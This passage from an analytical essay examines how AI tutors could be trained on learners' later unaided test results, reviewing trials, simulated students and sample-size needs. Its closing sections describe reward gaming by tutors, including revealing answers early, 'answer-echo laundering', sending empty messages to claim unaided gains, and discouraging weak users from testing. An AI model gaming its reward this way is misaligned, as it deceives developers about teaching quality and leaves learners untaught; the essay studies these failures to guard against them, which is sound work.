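| Main sample | 770 | 0.156 | Yes |
| Main sample, adjusted for background | 716 | 0.150 | Yes |
| With final-year students | 924 | 0.116 | No |
| With final-year students, adjusted | 839 | 0.114 | No |

The main result is a gain of 3.6 marks over the fixed-sequence group's average of 31.8. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, 94 dropped out or missed the exam, and the researchers excluded 29 from one classroom for cheating, as their preregistered plan required. They also excluded 154 final-year students, from both groups, whose course had started early. The algorithm began a month late for these students and covered only about half of their shortened course, so it was reasonable to expect a smaller effect. Still, the result is not very secure, because it is no longer statistically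 significant when these students are included.

By the rule above, a trial with about 385 students per group can reliably detect a difference of 0.20. If the true effect was 0.15, the trial had only about a 55% chance of producing a significant result, and trials with such low power tend to overestimate the effect when their results are significant. The 95% interval for the adjusted estimate runs from about 0.02 to 0.28.

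Chung and colleagues equate a gain of 0.15 standard deviations with six to nine months of schooling, which is striking for a five-month course. Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The outlet also noted that the students had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and that many had highly educated parents and some programming experience. The gain was 0.215 for beginners and about zero for students who already knew some Python, though the difference between the groups was not quite significant (P = 0.066).

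### What the Taipei algorithm optimised

The exam was used only to evaluate the algorithm and was marked after the algorithm had chosen its last problem. The algorithm's reward came from an estimate of what each student knew, updated after every problem.

The estimate uses the number of serious attempts a student needs to solve a standard problem, written SE. A language model counts these attempts from the student's code and ignores resubmissions that only fix typos or formatting. The algorithm assumes that SE starts at c₁ + c₂ and falls towards a floor of c₂ as the student practises:

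$$SE_{t+1} = (SE_t - c_2)\, e^{-\tau(1.2 + a_t)} + c_2$$

Here τ is the student's learning speed and a_t is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 to 3. The formula assumes that harder problems teach more. The values of c₁, c₂ and τ are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a list of plausible combinations and gives more weight to those that fit the student's record.

It then calculates how much of the original gap to the floor remains, (SE − c₂)/c₁. The right difficulty level is easy when more than 60% of the gap remains, medium between 40% and 60%, hard between 20% and 40%, and very hard below 20%. Choosing the right level earns a reward of 1, which drops by 0.25 for each level the choice is off. Before each problem, the algorithm simulates the next ten problems many times and chooses the level for the first one that gives the highest expected total reward.

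If the estimates are right, a fast learner (τ = 0.3) gets two easy problems, one medium and one hard before moving on to very hard ones. A slow learner (τ = 0.1) gets five easy, two medium and two hard first.

This design makes reinforcement learning with real students practical because the algorithm gets a reward after every problem instead of waiting for the exam. But how well the algorithm works depends on its assumptions. The researchers set the 20%, 40% and 60% thresholds by hand, using data from a pilot study, and exam scores could not correct a poor choice. An algorithm trained on later independent success would have learned such thresholds from the results.

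The trial also leaves it unclear whether personal adjustment caused the benefit. Students in the adaptive group got harder problems on average, so a harder sequence for everyone might have worked just as well. Chung and colleagues argue against this using the pilot, where the order of difficulty was random and average difficulty did not significantly predict exam scores. But that analysis covers only 28 students, and its estimate was large and positive (0.417, with a standard error of 0.358), so it can't rule out the explanation.

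Longer practice may also explain the gain. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module and the others for half an hour or less. The researchers attribute nearly all the gain to extra time and attempts, although they caution that the relationship may not be causal. Getting volunteers to practise for twice as long is useful, but it doesn't show that they learned more per hour.

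In the same trial, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of three teaching styles: asking students to explain their reasoning, using repetition and quick feedback, or acting as a study partner. The styles made no significant difference to exam scores. With standard errors of about 0.08, the trial would probably have missed any difference much below 0.2, so a developer who wants to use exam results to train how a tutor words its replies would need a far larger trial.

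### The earlier record

For decades, researchers have used algorithms to choose exercises, and Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed the results in 2019. Chung and colleagues started from the real-world trials in that review, searched for later ones, and listed 31 results. By their count, 14 were significant, 12 were not, and five were mixed or held only for some students or under some conditions.

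Only ten of these 31 trials had the 1,422 people that the rule requires for a difference of 0.15, so many of the null results are inconclusive. The significant results also need careful interpretation, since several came from comparing the algorithm with a random order of problems, which few teachers would choose. Three trials used a comparison much like the one in Taipei, with problems of increasing difficulty. None of them found a significant benefit, but they had only 73, 92 and 212 participants.

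### Learning from 142 people

A developer can save a lot by giving the algorithm less to decide. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose which of two sets of physical exercises suited a fictional person. The algorithm only chose which kind of help to give on each question and didn't write any of it. The four options were no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation that people could click to see.

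The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who got different kinds of help largely at random. Each person answered 24 questions in the phases with help and nine test questions without it. The researchers then used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored records. To reward learning, they scored each piece of help by the person's later unaided answer on the same topic.

The algorithm distinguished 64 situations by the topic, whether the AI was right, what the person already knew and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. There were four kinds of help in each situation, so it had to estimate 256 values from 3,408 decisions, or about 13 per value. Participants received $2.40 each, so pay for the whole training set came to less than $400.

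Buçinca and colleagues trained one policy for immediate accuracy and another for learning, then tested them on 316 new people and later on 964. In both experiments, people with high enthusiasm for thinking and people with low enthusiasm both gave significantly more correct answers with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation.

The learning policy had a much smaller effect. It never produced significantly more learning than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, it beat the accuracy policy on the later test, but only among people who enjoyed effortful thinking less (P = 0.02). The second experiment did not repeat that result. It divided 964 people among six policies and two personality groups, with about 80 people in each combination, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.45 but not a small one.

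Part of the reason is that the learning policy had only about 850 results to learn from, while the accuracy policy had 3,408. Each decision came with an immediate answer, but four decisions about a topic shared one later answer. The researchers also suspect that none of the four kinds of help taught people very much. If so, more data wouldn't have helped, because the algorithm could only choose among those four.

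### Choosing among 20 prompts

*Learning to Prompt* tried a somewhat larger set of options on a commercial platform. Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) worked with Futurewhiz, which tutors Dutch high-school students. Their algorithm chose one of 20 prompts for each conversation, based on the subject and topic. For example, one prompt told the tutor to coach the student step by step, and another told it to let the student do the explaining.

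After some training on simulated students, the algorithm learned from real conversations every day. In 80% of cases it used the prompt it currently rated best, and in the rest it chose more randomly so that it could keep learning. This limited how many students got a lower-rated prompt. The algorithm had favoured the prompt that made students explain, but it switched to the coaching prompt after feedback from real students.

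The reward was a score calculated from a language model's answers to 14 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the student had understood. The researchers used this score instead of a follow-up test because most students never went on to a practice exercise. Across 656 conversations with 359 students, the rate of going on to an exercise was 19.1% when the algorithm used the prompt it rated highest, 19.6% with the company's standard prompt, and 28.1% when the algorithm chose more randomly. None of these differences was significant. Average scores were practically the same, at 0.565 for the algorithm and 0.569 for the standard prompt.

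Twenty prompts and 13 subjects make 260 combinations, with only about two and a half conversations for each. That is very little evidence, even if the algorithm could share some of it between subjects. Comparing all 20 prompts on a follow-up test, with 711 people for each, would take 14,220 people for a single subject. Comparing four would take 2,844. Testing fewer prompts is probably the easiest way for a developer to reduce the number of people needed, and teachers can often rule out the weakest prompts before any student sees them.

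### Missing results, consent and privacy

Missing results also increase the number of conversations a test needs. If one conversation in five on the Dutch platform leads to an exercise, 711 results per group require about 3,555 conversations per group. As with late tests, the students who go on to an exercise may not be typical.

In Taipei only 9% of enrolled students did not complete the exam, although it came months after the first lesson. Students needed to pass it to earn a certificate that counted towards college applications. Few developers can offer anything as valuable. After all exclusions, the researchers had lost 26.7% of the fixed-sequence group and 26.2% of the adaptive group. The similar losses are reassuring, but different kinds of student may still have left each group.

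Treating participants fairly can make an experiment less informative. In the Taipei researchers' pilot, students switched versions of the course after the midterm so that nobody was stuck with one version. By the final exam, everyone had used more than one, so the researchers could only draw conclusions from data collected before the switch.

Participants also need to know that they are in an experiment. The Taipei students gave informed consent without knowing exactly how the researchers would assign the problem sequences. For the Dutch study, the researchers obtained consent through agreements with the tutoring platform, and the company processed the conversations in a closed system under European data-protection rules. It is less clear how much a pupil would have understood from such an agreement, since someone who accepts a platform's terms may not expect it to vary their teaching to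 compare results.

A late test creates a further privacy problem, because the developer has to link a conversation to the same person's score weeks later. The Taipei platform used government accounts tied to students' academic records, and the researchers saw only de-identified data. An ordinary chatbot company would have to keep some identifier for the whole period. To train the wording of replies, it would also have to keep the conversations, since training changes the probability of each word. Having the algorithm choose among only a few options helps with privacy as well as cost, because the company can record the choice and a few facts about the situation, then delete the conversation.

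### How companies use later results

So far, companies seem to use later results mainly to evaluate their tutors, rather than to train them. Google's LearnLM team used questions from the next topic to compare its supervised tutor with human tutors. Futurewhiz's algorithm learned from a model's ratings, and the researchers looked at exercise results afterwards. This makes sense because comparing two finished tutors takes far fewer people than training one.

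Evaluation and training are not entirely separate, however. A company that tests ten versions of a tutor and releases the one with the best follow-up scores is selecting for later independent success, though very slowly, and also for luck. If all ten versions were equally good and 711 people tested each, the winner would still score about 0.06 standard deviations above the average by chance. The company would need to test the winner on new people to measure how good it was.

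## Simulated learners in place of people

A developer who can't afford thousands of human learners can simulate them with a program. A simulated learner costs little per session, never drops out and can restart the same lesson from the same point. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* found simulated students in 14 of the 88 studies it coded. Simulated learners are useful for training only if the teaching that helps them also helps people, which depends a good deal on how the program represents learning.

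### Four kinds of simulated learner

| Kind | What changes when it "learns" | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of mastery | The probability that the student has a skill | The tutor's words |
| Strong language model playing a student | How it plays the role | A real limit on what it can do |
| Weaker frozen model | The conversation in front of it | People's mistakes and memory |
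| Model trained on one student's records | The conversation in front of it | Often, how that student responds to teaching |

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from the 1990s, is the best-known statistical model of mastery. It assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it, and it tracks the probability p that the student has it. Its four parameters are the starting value of p, the chance ℓ of acquiring the skill at each attempt, the chance s that a student with the skill slips, and the chance g that a student without it guesses correctly. After a correct answer, the model first revises p and then allows for learning:

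$$p' = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)g} \qquad p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')\,\ell$$

Suppose a student has a 30% chance of being able to add fractions (p = 0.30), with s = 0.10, g = 0.20 and ℓ = 0.15. A correct answer raises p to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the allowance for learning then raises it to 0.71. A wrong answer would lower p to 0.05, and the allowance for learning would then raise it to 0.19. The predicted chance of solving the next problem is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g, so a correct answer raises it from 0.41 to 0.70.

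A developer can run the same model forwards as a simulated learner. The program randomly sets whether the student already has the skill, generates answers with the right rate of slips and guesses, and lets the student acquire the skill with probability ℓ after each attempt. But ℓ stays at 0.15 whether the tutor asks an excellent question or just says "try again". The model can therefore help to choose exercises, as a related model did in the Taipei trial, but it can't be used to teach a tutor how to word an explanation. The original version also has no parameter for forgetting, although later versions do.

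Another common approach is to tell a strong language model to act as a student, perhaps a 12-year-old who confuses area with perimeter. This learner can respond to any explanation in ordinary language. But the model could already solve the problem before the explanation, so its apparent learning is only a change in how it plays the role.

Eduardo's learner is a weaker frozen model that makes its own mistakes. If a hint turns its wrong answer into a right one, the hint has changed what the model can do, at least while the conversation is in its context. But a small model's mistakes may not resemble a child's. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that strong models beat the average student at every grade, while weaker ones matched students only by coincidence. Telling a model which grade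 to imitate changed its performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched students across both subjects and all grades.

### A model for each student

The remaining kind of simulated learner learns from a real student's records. *StudentSim*, a Microsoft Research paper of September 2026, describes a separate simulator for each of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. One person leaves few records, so the training has two stages. The pooled stage trains a 4-billion-parameter model on records from many students of the same subject, and the model learns their common mistakes. The personal stage trains a copy of that model on one student's earlier records, and the researchers keep the later records for testing.

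In chess, the pooled stage used 100,000 records from 100 players, and the personal stage used 1,000 from each player. In a test on three players, the researchers filled the pooled stage with one player's records repeated 100 times, and both of the scores described below fell, by about five and seven points. In mathematics, the personal stage had only 153 records per student, enough for three training updates, so those simulators may not capture individual students very well.

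Four fifths of the records in each training mix contain a problem and the student's answer. The rest start with a wrong answer and add a tutor's guidance and the corrected answer it was leading to. The two scores follow the same division. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulator's answers match the student's own. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the corrected answer after reading the guidance. For chess player i, they are

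$$\mathcal{F}_i = \frac{\text{positions where it predicts the player's move}}{\text{positions tested}} \qquad \mathcal{R}_i = \frac{\text{mistakes it revises to the engine's best move}}{\text{mistakes tested}}$$

The engine is Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. The table shows the students' averages in each subject next to those for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the researchers prompted with each student's profile.

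| Subject | Fidelity (StudentSim / GPT-5.4) | Responsiveness (StudentSim / GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 / 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.71 |

The 28-point lead in chess fidelity overstates what the training achieved. The StudentSim simulators received part of their input from Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating. They were given its five most likely moves, and GPT-5.4 wasn't. Maia2 scored 0.45 on its own, so the simulators' gain over it, about six points, is a fairer estimate of the training's effect. That gain is still useful. In one position where three players had made three different moves, their simulators predicted all three, while Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone.

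The mathematics score is harder to interpret. The simulator had to pick the student's recorded answer from up to four options, and 70.6% of the recorded answers were correct. A program that always picked the correct answer could therefore have scored as much as 0.71, above StudentSim's 0.64, without representing any student's mistakes.

Guidance responsiveness has a more basic problem, because it doesn't compare the simulator with what a student did after guidance. In chess and mathematics, language models wrote the guidance after the fact, so the real student never saw it. The simulator is instead scored against the engine's move or the correct answer. A score of 0.91 means the simulator follows guidance to the best move about nine times out of ten, and real club players might do so far less often. A small share of guided records was also enough to train this behavior. In one comparison,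 a model trained without guided records scored 0.17, while one with guided records as 2.5% of its training scored 0.83.

The score varies with how much of the answer the tutor reveals. The simulator played the right move 99.6% of the time when the tutor explained the mistake and stated the move. When the tutor only asked leading questions, the simulator played it 76% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4. The result with leading questions is better evidence that the simulator can use a hint, but not that it uses hints as its player would.

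### A chess tutor trained on revised moves

The researchers then used the pooled chess simulator, without the personal stage, to train a tutor. In each episode, the tutor sees a position and a real player's bad move and writes some guidance. The frozen simulator reads the guidance and chooses a new move for the same position. If q is Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), the reward is

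$$R = \tanh\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{revised}} - q_{\text{wrong}}}{500}\right) \times e^{-2(1-a)} \times e^{-3b}$$

with the difference capped at 1,500 centipawns either way. Here a is the estimated probability that the guidance follows the preferred teaching style, which was to ask questions, and b is a weighted estimate of how badly it misdescribes the board. For example, a revision worth 400 centipawns gives 0.66 for the move. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the other factors are 0.67 and 0.74, and the reward is 0.33.

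Eight competitive players rated the result without knowing which tutor had written what. They gave 74 sets of ratings over 30 positions, and each set covered all three tutors.

| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Guidance quality (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
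| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

*StudentSim* attributes the improvement to the trained simulator, but only that simulator's reward included factors for style and accuracy. Those are two of the three qualities that the players rated, and the tutor improved most on them. The researchers say the factors come from the simulator's internal activity, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That's true of their design, but the accuracy factor was trained using a rule-based checker and GPT-5.4's labels, and a developer could presumably have added a similar check to either reward. A fair test of the simulator would give all the tutors the same checks. The remaining lead in guidance quality is 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and more accurate guidance could explain some of that too.

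The reward also doesn't test whether a student can later succeed alone. The simulator revises its move on the practised position with the guidance still in view, so guidance that names the move can earn full marks for the move. The style factor discourages this, but only because the researchers chose a style based on questions. To test whether the student can succeed alone, they would have to hide the guidance and set a new position that needs the same idea. They didn't measure whether anyone plays better chess after using the tutor, and leave that to a study with real students.

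### Teaching a model and then testing it alone

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, come closer to a test of later success, though their students are all language models. Their company, Sakana AI, wanted a small model that could write good training material for others. The teacher receives a problem together with its solution, and only has to write the explanation that connects them. A student model then reads the problem and the explanation, and the program checks how probable the student finds each token of the solution:

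$$r = \underbrace{\text{avg}\{\log \pi_s\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s\}}_{\text{how well the student predicts the solution}} - \;\lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

Here π_s is the student's probability for a solution token, and α and λ are weights. The minimum is included because an average can hide a step that the student can't follow. If a solution has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average logarithm is −0.88, but the minimum is −2.30.

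If the reward had only that part, the teacher could score very well by repeating the solution in its explanation. The term r^KL is meant to prevent this. It compares the probabilities that the teacher gives to the words of the explanation with the probabilities given by a student who has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. The term grows when the teacher writes words that the student would find very unlikely. For example, a teacher that has the solution can easily predict "The answer is 8" in the first line, but the student can't. Each step therefore has to follow from what the student has already seen.

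The program computes this reward immediately, without changing the student's parameters. Afterwards, the researchers trained new students on explanations of about 17,000 problems and tested them on other problems without explanations. A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.2% on three hard mathematics and science tests before this training. It averaged 49.5% after training on the small teacher's explanations and 46.6% after training on edited explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a model roughly a hundred times the teacher's size. The gain over no training is much clearer than the lead over DeepSeek-R1, which is not very secure because the two scores on one of the tests differed by a single problem out of 30.

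Cetin and colleagues also checked whether their immediate reward predicts later results. Before the reinforcement learning began, the teacher wrote 16 explanations of every problem. The researchers ranked each problem's explanations by reward, put the top-ranked ones in one training set, the second-ranked ones in another and so on, and trained a new student on each of the 16 sets. The rank of the explanations correlated with the students' later scores at above 0.89. Each set averages over thousands of explanations, so the reward may be much less reliable for a single one. The relationship may also have weakened once the teacher had trained to raise the reward.

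### How simulated students differ from real ones

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated replies with those of real students at the same point in the same conversation. Each simulator received the conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. They used online sessions in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics, and tested the simulators on 382 of those sessions.

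| Simulator | Same type of reply | Right or wrong, as the student was | Same error, if the student was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a student | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how replies would be scored | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Small model trained on real sessions | 67% | 57% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the student's real behaviour | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |

The last column is the clearest evidence of feigned confusion, because the prompted models almost never made the student's mistake. This was true even in the top row, which used nearly the same prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for their learner. The middle column makes the prompted models look better than they are, since most replies from both the students and the models were correct. Three people with experience of teaching mathematics judged a smaller set of replies and found a similar pattern,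 with errors matching in 4% of cases for the plain GPT-4.1 prompt.

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score 100%, because a student might make a different mistake on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues say they don't know what the upper limit is. Still, a tutor gets little practice at correcting real students' mistakes if the simulated learners make different ones. Training on real sessions helped the simulators match students' style more than their errors. The small model's replies became too short after a further round of training (2.3 words on average, against 4.1 for real students and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 with an example conversation), and all the simulators wrote similarly for every student.

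A model playing a student still has the knowledge it is meant to lack, and may use it. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox, because developers train models to be broadly capable and to correct themselves, then ask them to be partly ignorant. For example, a model playing a student who can't add fractions may produce the whole method when the tutor says only "look at the bottom numbers". The tutor then earns a reward for a vague hint that would leave a real beginner stuck.

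Yuan and colleagues want developers to state what the simulated student knows, where its errors come from and how both change with teaching. They grade simulators from E0, where the developer specifies none of this, to E4, where human data determine both the student's performance and how it changes. StudentSim's chess simulators are only halfway to E4, because real games determine the moves they start with, but language models wrote the guidance and Stockfish chose the response to it.

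A simulator and a judge can also share a bias. If one language model plays the student and judges the teaching, it may follow a smooth explanation easily and rate it as clear for the same reason, so its rating adds little evidence. Eduardo reduces this risk by using a different company's model for the learner, the training judge and the final judge. Models from different companies may still share some blind spots, since much of their training text is probably similar, so only a test with people can provide a check independent of the models.

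Simulated learners may also learn too fast. For example, real students might pass a test 30% of the time after one hint and 60% after five, while the simulated learner passes 90% of the time after either. A reward that also discourages long sessions would then train the tutor to stop after one hint. StudentSim, which is highly responsive to guidance, may have this problem, because the researchers trained it to accept guidance and didn't measure how often people do.

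Teachers notice some of these differences. Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, asked teachers to tutor language models that were playing students. According to the summary in *StudentSim*, the teachers found them too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language, and inconsistent from one message to the next. The attentiveness probably matters most for training, because a tutor has no reason to learn to keep a person's interest if the simulated learner reads every word of a dull explanation.

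### Why a frozen learner can't forget

The time since a lesson has no effect on what a frozen model retains. As long as the developer keeps the notes from the lesson in the model's context, its chance of solving a problem stays exactly what it was straight after the lesson. If the developer removes them, the chance returns to what it was before the lesson.

So a delayed test of a frozen learner can never reverse the order of two teaching methods. In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, students tested after five minutes remembered 81% of a passage they had reread and 75% of one they had practiced recalling. After a week, the scores were 42% for rereading and 56% for practicing recall. A frozen learner that matched the five-minute scores would score 81% and 75% again a week later if it still had its notes, and would score the same for both methods if it didn't. A tutor trained on this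 learner cannot discover that the benefits of practicing recall last longer.

Telling the model that a week has passed doesn't solve this, because the model would act out forgetting just as it acts out confusion. If a developer instead deleted some of the learner's notes at random, the tutor could learn to exploit the deletion rule. For example, if each note has a 50% chance of surviving, getting the learner to write the same point three times raises the chance that at least one copy survives from 50% to 87.5%, whether or not that repetition would help a person remember it.

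A statistical model can include forgetting more directly, but it needs more than one forgetting rate, because multiplying 81% and 75% by the same fraction leaves them in the same order. To reproduce the reversal, the model would have to keep 52% of what students gained from rereading and 75% of what they gained from recall. Only delayed tests on people can supply those two numbers.

Student models like those of Cetin and colleagues offer another way to simulate forgetting. Training changes their parameters, so they retain some of what they learned after the explanation is removed, and further training on other material can then make them forget some of it. However, using them in a tutor's reward would require training a new student after every lesson, and it is unclear whether a model would forget in the same pattern as a person. Yuan and colleagues count forgetting as part of simulating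 learning, and *StudentSim* leaves it to future work.

### What would make a simulator good enough

To be useful for training, a simulated learner has to rank teaching methods as delayed tests on people do. It doesn't have to sound like a student. It could write in perfect grammar and score 30 points too high on every test, as long as better teaching still earned a higher score. Realistic replies alone don't show that the ranking is right, because a simulator that sounds exactly like a 12-year-old could still score higher after worse teaching.

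A developer can check this in the same way as an early test that stands in for a late one. Say the developer tries eight styles of teaching on the simulator and on randomly assigned people, whose test comes after the delay that matters. Eight styles form 28 pairs. If the human results clearly separate 18 of those pairs and the simulator puts 16 of the 18 in the same order, the agreement on a scale from −1 to 1 is

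$$\tau = \frac{16 - 2}{18} = 0.78$$

The experiment requires 5,688 people, or 711 per style, to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. This is a large sample, but the developer can reuse the results to check other simulators.

If all eight styles rank the same way after five minutes and after a week, a frozen learner can pass without representing memory at all. The set should include pairs like rereading and recall, whose order changes over time, at least one style that gives the user the solution, and some styles that the developer didn't use to build the simulator. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend checking simulators separately for different demographic groups, since a simulator that ranks styles correctly on average may still get the order wrong for some students.

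Even if a simulator correctly predicts which tutoring styles help people more, it may not correctly predict the effects of small changes in wording. Two attempts by the same tutor may differ by a single sentence, and developers can't afford a human test large enough to detect the effect of such a small difference. They have to rely on the simulator for these comparisons and check that doing so doesn't push training in the wrong direction.

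### Training on models and checking on people

A mixed scheme uses simulated learners for the many small comparisons and people for a few large ones. It could work as follows:

1. Test several teaching styles on people after a delay, and reject any simulator that ranks them differently.
2. Train the tutor on the simulator for a limited number of updates.
3. Randomly assign new people to the trained tutor or to the last approved version, and test them alone after the same delay.
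4. If the new version does better, approve it and continue. If it doesn't, return to the approved version and use the new results to correct the simulator.
5. At the end, compare the final tutor with the original one, and with no tutor, on people who took no part in the earlier checks.

Scarlatos and colleagues also recommend randomised tests with real students before an AI tutor is widely used. Checks during training can also catch a problem before further training makes it much worse.

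A run of 100 updates, checked after every 25, needs four checks. If each check uses 711 people for each of two versions, the four checks need 5,688 people, compared with 25,600 conversations for a run that uses people throughout. With a one-week delay, the total wait falls from nearly two years to four weeks.

Suppose a round of training makes the tutor worse by 0.05 standard deviations. If the decision rule in step 4 is to go back to the old version only after a statistically significant decline, a check of this size will miss the problem about five times in six, and four such rounds would add up to a loss of 0.20. If the rule is instead to keep whichever version scores higher, the developer will make the right choice about five times in six. The developer will also throw away about half of the new versions that are exactly as good as the old ones, which wastes some computing but harms nobody.

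The developer can also combine the two kinds of evidence when estimating how much better the new version is:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \Delta_{\text{simulated, many learners}} + \left(\Delta_{\text{people}} - \Delta_{\text{simulated, same people}}\right)$$

Each Δ is the new version's average score minus the old version's. The bracket measures the simulator's error on the people in the check, and adding it corrects the estimate from the large simulated sample. The corrected estimate is less noisy than the human result alone only if the simulator predicts which individuals will do well. When human and simulated scores vary by the same amount, their correlation has to be above 0.5. Otherwise, the developer does better to use the human result alone. Simulators trained on individual records might reach that level if the records include how those people did on later tests without help.

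## How an assistant can still raise the score without teaching

The argument for rewarding later independent success assumes that the score can rise only if the user's own ability improves. Changing the problem, hiding the assistant's words and delaying the test all help, but none of them guarantees this. Gaming the score means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. This requires no intention to cheat, because if a few conversations score well for a bad reason, training makes similar conversations more likely.

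| Part of the measurement | How the score can rise without learning |
|---|---|
| The learner's own words | The learner copies out the answer, or drills for the expected question |
| The first score | It starts too low, or the learner improves without help |
| The group tested | Strong users take the test and weak ones stay away |
| What the learner keeps | Notes or tools do the work |
| The simulator or judge | It responds to something other than good teaching |

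### Behaviour the reward favours or tolerates

Some bad behaviour raises the reward, while some leaves it unchanged. Without its gates, the small Eduardo tutor handed over 61% of solutions for no extra gain, so handing them over neither raised nor lowered the reward.

In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to guide groups of simulated medical students through a case, as a doctor does on a ward round. In early experiments, the reward emphasised whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis. This favoured giving the diagnosis away, and the tutor learned to reveal it too soon, so the students could answer correctly without having examined the evidence. The final reward also scores how well the tutor guides students with questions, so revealing the diagnosis early loses marks even when it is correct. Whether the loss is large enough to deter the tutor depends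 on how the parts of the reward are weighted, as with the penalty used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues.

The two kinds of behaviour need to be caught at different rates. Suppose honest teaching earns an average reward of 0.25, and a judge replaces the reward with −0.2 whenever it catches a trick. If an undetected trick also earns 0.25, even occasional detection makes it worse than teaching on average. If it earns 0.50, the judge has to catch it more than about 36% of the time. The judge's detection rate is also likely to fall during training, because training favours the versions of the trick that the judge misses.

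### Answers that survive the mask

Macina and colleagues observed a trick they call "answer-echo laundering" while developing Eduardo. The tutor tells the learner the answer and asks them to repeat it, so the masked test hides the tutor's message but not the learner's copy. In the earlier example with m² − 2m − 7 = 0, copying the answer 8 doesn't help on the variant, but copying a line that explains that 7 can replace m² − 2m can help.

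Eduardo's correctness gate forbids such dictation. Its handover gate counts a question as telling the learner what to do if the question performs the key step, as in "what do you get when you factor out x?" Macina and colleagues also read conversations themselves and had an independent judge score how much of the work the learner did.

Paraphrase is harder to police, because asking students to put an idea in their own words can be good teaching. Whether it is depends on who produced the idea first. In one test conversation, the trained 27B tutor asked for the key difference between two number sequences, and the student replied that one adds two each time and the other multiplies by two. On the same problem, the untrained model gave that explanation itself, and the student answered "Okay." If the untrained model had then asked for a restatement, the second student might have written nearly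 the same sentence as the first. A masked test would score the two sentences the same, so the developer needs a judge that reads the whole conversation.

An assistant can also drill users on the expected test question, like the tutor that taught a rule about constants without explaining it. The developer should vary the kinds of change in the test and occasionally have people write new kinds of change that were not in the assistant's training.

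### A first score that is too low

When the reward is the gain between two test scores, an assistant can increase it by lowering the first score as well as by raising the last one. Say a user can solve 50% of problems but scores 30% on a confusingly worded first test. If the user later scores 50% on a clear one, the normalized gain is 0.29, even though the user has learned nothing.

Eduardo rules this out by measuring the learner before the conversation begins. With people, a separate program should set the first test before the assistant sends any message. This is harder when users return often, because the end of one session affects the start of the next.

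If a developer applied Eduardo's formula to a series of sessions, an assistant could also raise its score when a user got worse and then recovered. The formula divides gains by the room for improvement but counts losses as plain differences. A user's fall from 50% to 30% lowers the assistant's score by 0.20, and their return to 50% raises it by 0.29, so the assistant gains 0.09 even though the user is back where they started. Using plain differences in both directions would make the two changes cancel. The problem doesn't arise in Eduardo itself, where each conversation has a new learner.

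An assistant can also take credit for progress that the learner would have made alone. Macina and colleagues saw tutors send messages with no content and collect the learner's unaided gain. The untrained 4B tutor shows how large that gain might be. Although 70% of its messages reached the learner empty, the learner still gained 0.10, perhaps because it could reuse its own work on the practised problem. (The other 30% of messages may have helped too.)

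The incentive to say nothing is stronger for a tutor that makes many mistakes. If good teaching scores 0.25, failing a gate scores −0.2 and empty messages always score 0.10, teaching has the higher average score only when the tutor fails a gate less than a third of the time. The correctness gate therefore also fails a tutor that never engages with the problem. A tutor could still do very little by asking "What would you try next?" at every turn.

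A developer could measure how much the learner gains without teaching by running the same learner with a dummy tutor that only writes "go on", then subtract that gain from the tutor's score. In this example, saying nothing would then earn zero and teaching would earn 0.15. Because the penalty stays at −0.2, a tutor could fail the gates up to 43% of the time, rather than 33%, before saying nothing scored better. This helps somewhat, but a tutor that fails more often than that would still score higher by keeping quiet.

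### Easy users and missing results

Unlike Eduardo's tutor, which can't choose its learner or its problem, a general-purpose assistant can steer people towards topics where quick gains are easy, or discourage those who are struggling.

Employment services have a similar problem. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied providers whose contracts moved from partly to fully performance-based pay. They found evidence of "cream skimming", in which providers favour the clients who are easiest to place, and of other gaming, but these had little effect on programme outcomes. Full performance pay appeared to increase job placements among the more readily employable but not how long their jobs lasted, a result that would have counted as success under a reward for placements.

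Optional tests give an assistant another way to raise the score, because the pass rate rises when weaker users stay away. An assistant might cause this without mentioning the test, for example by making struggling users feel they have no chance.

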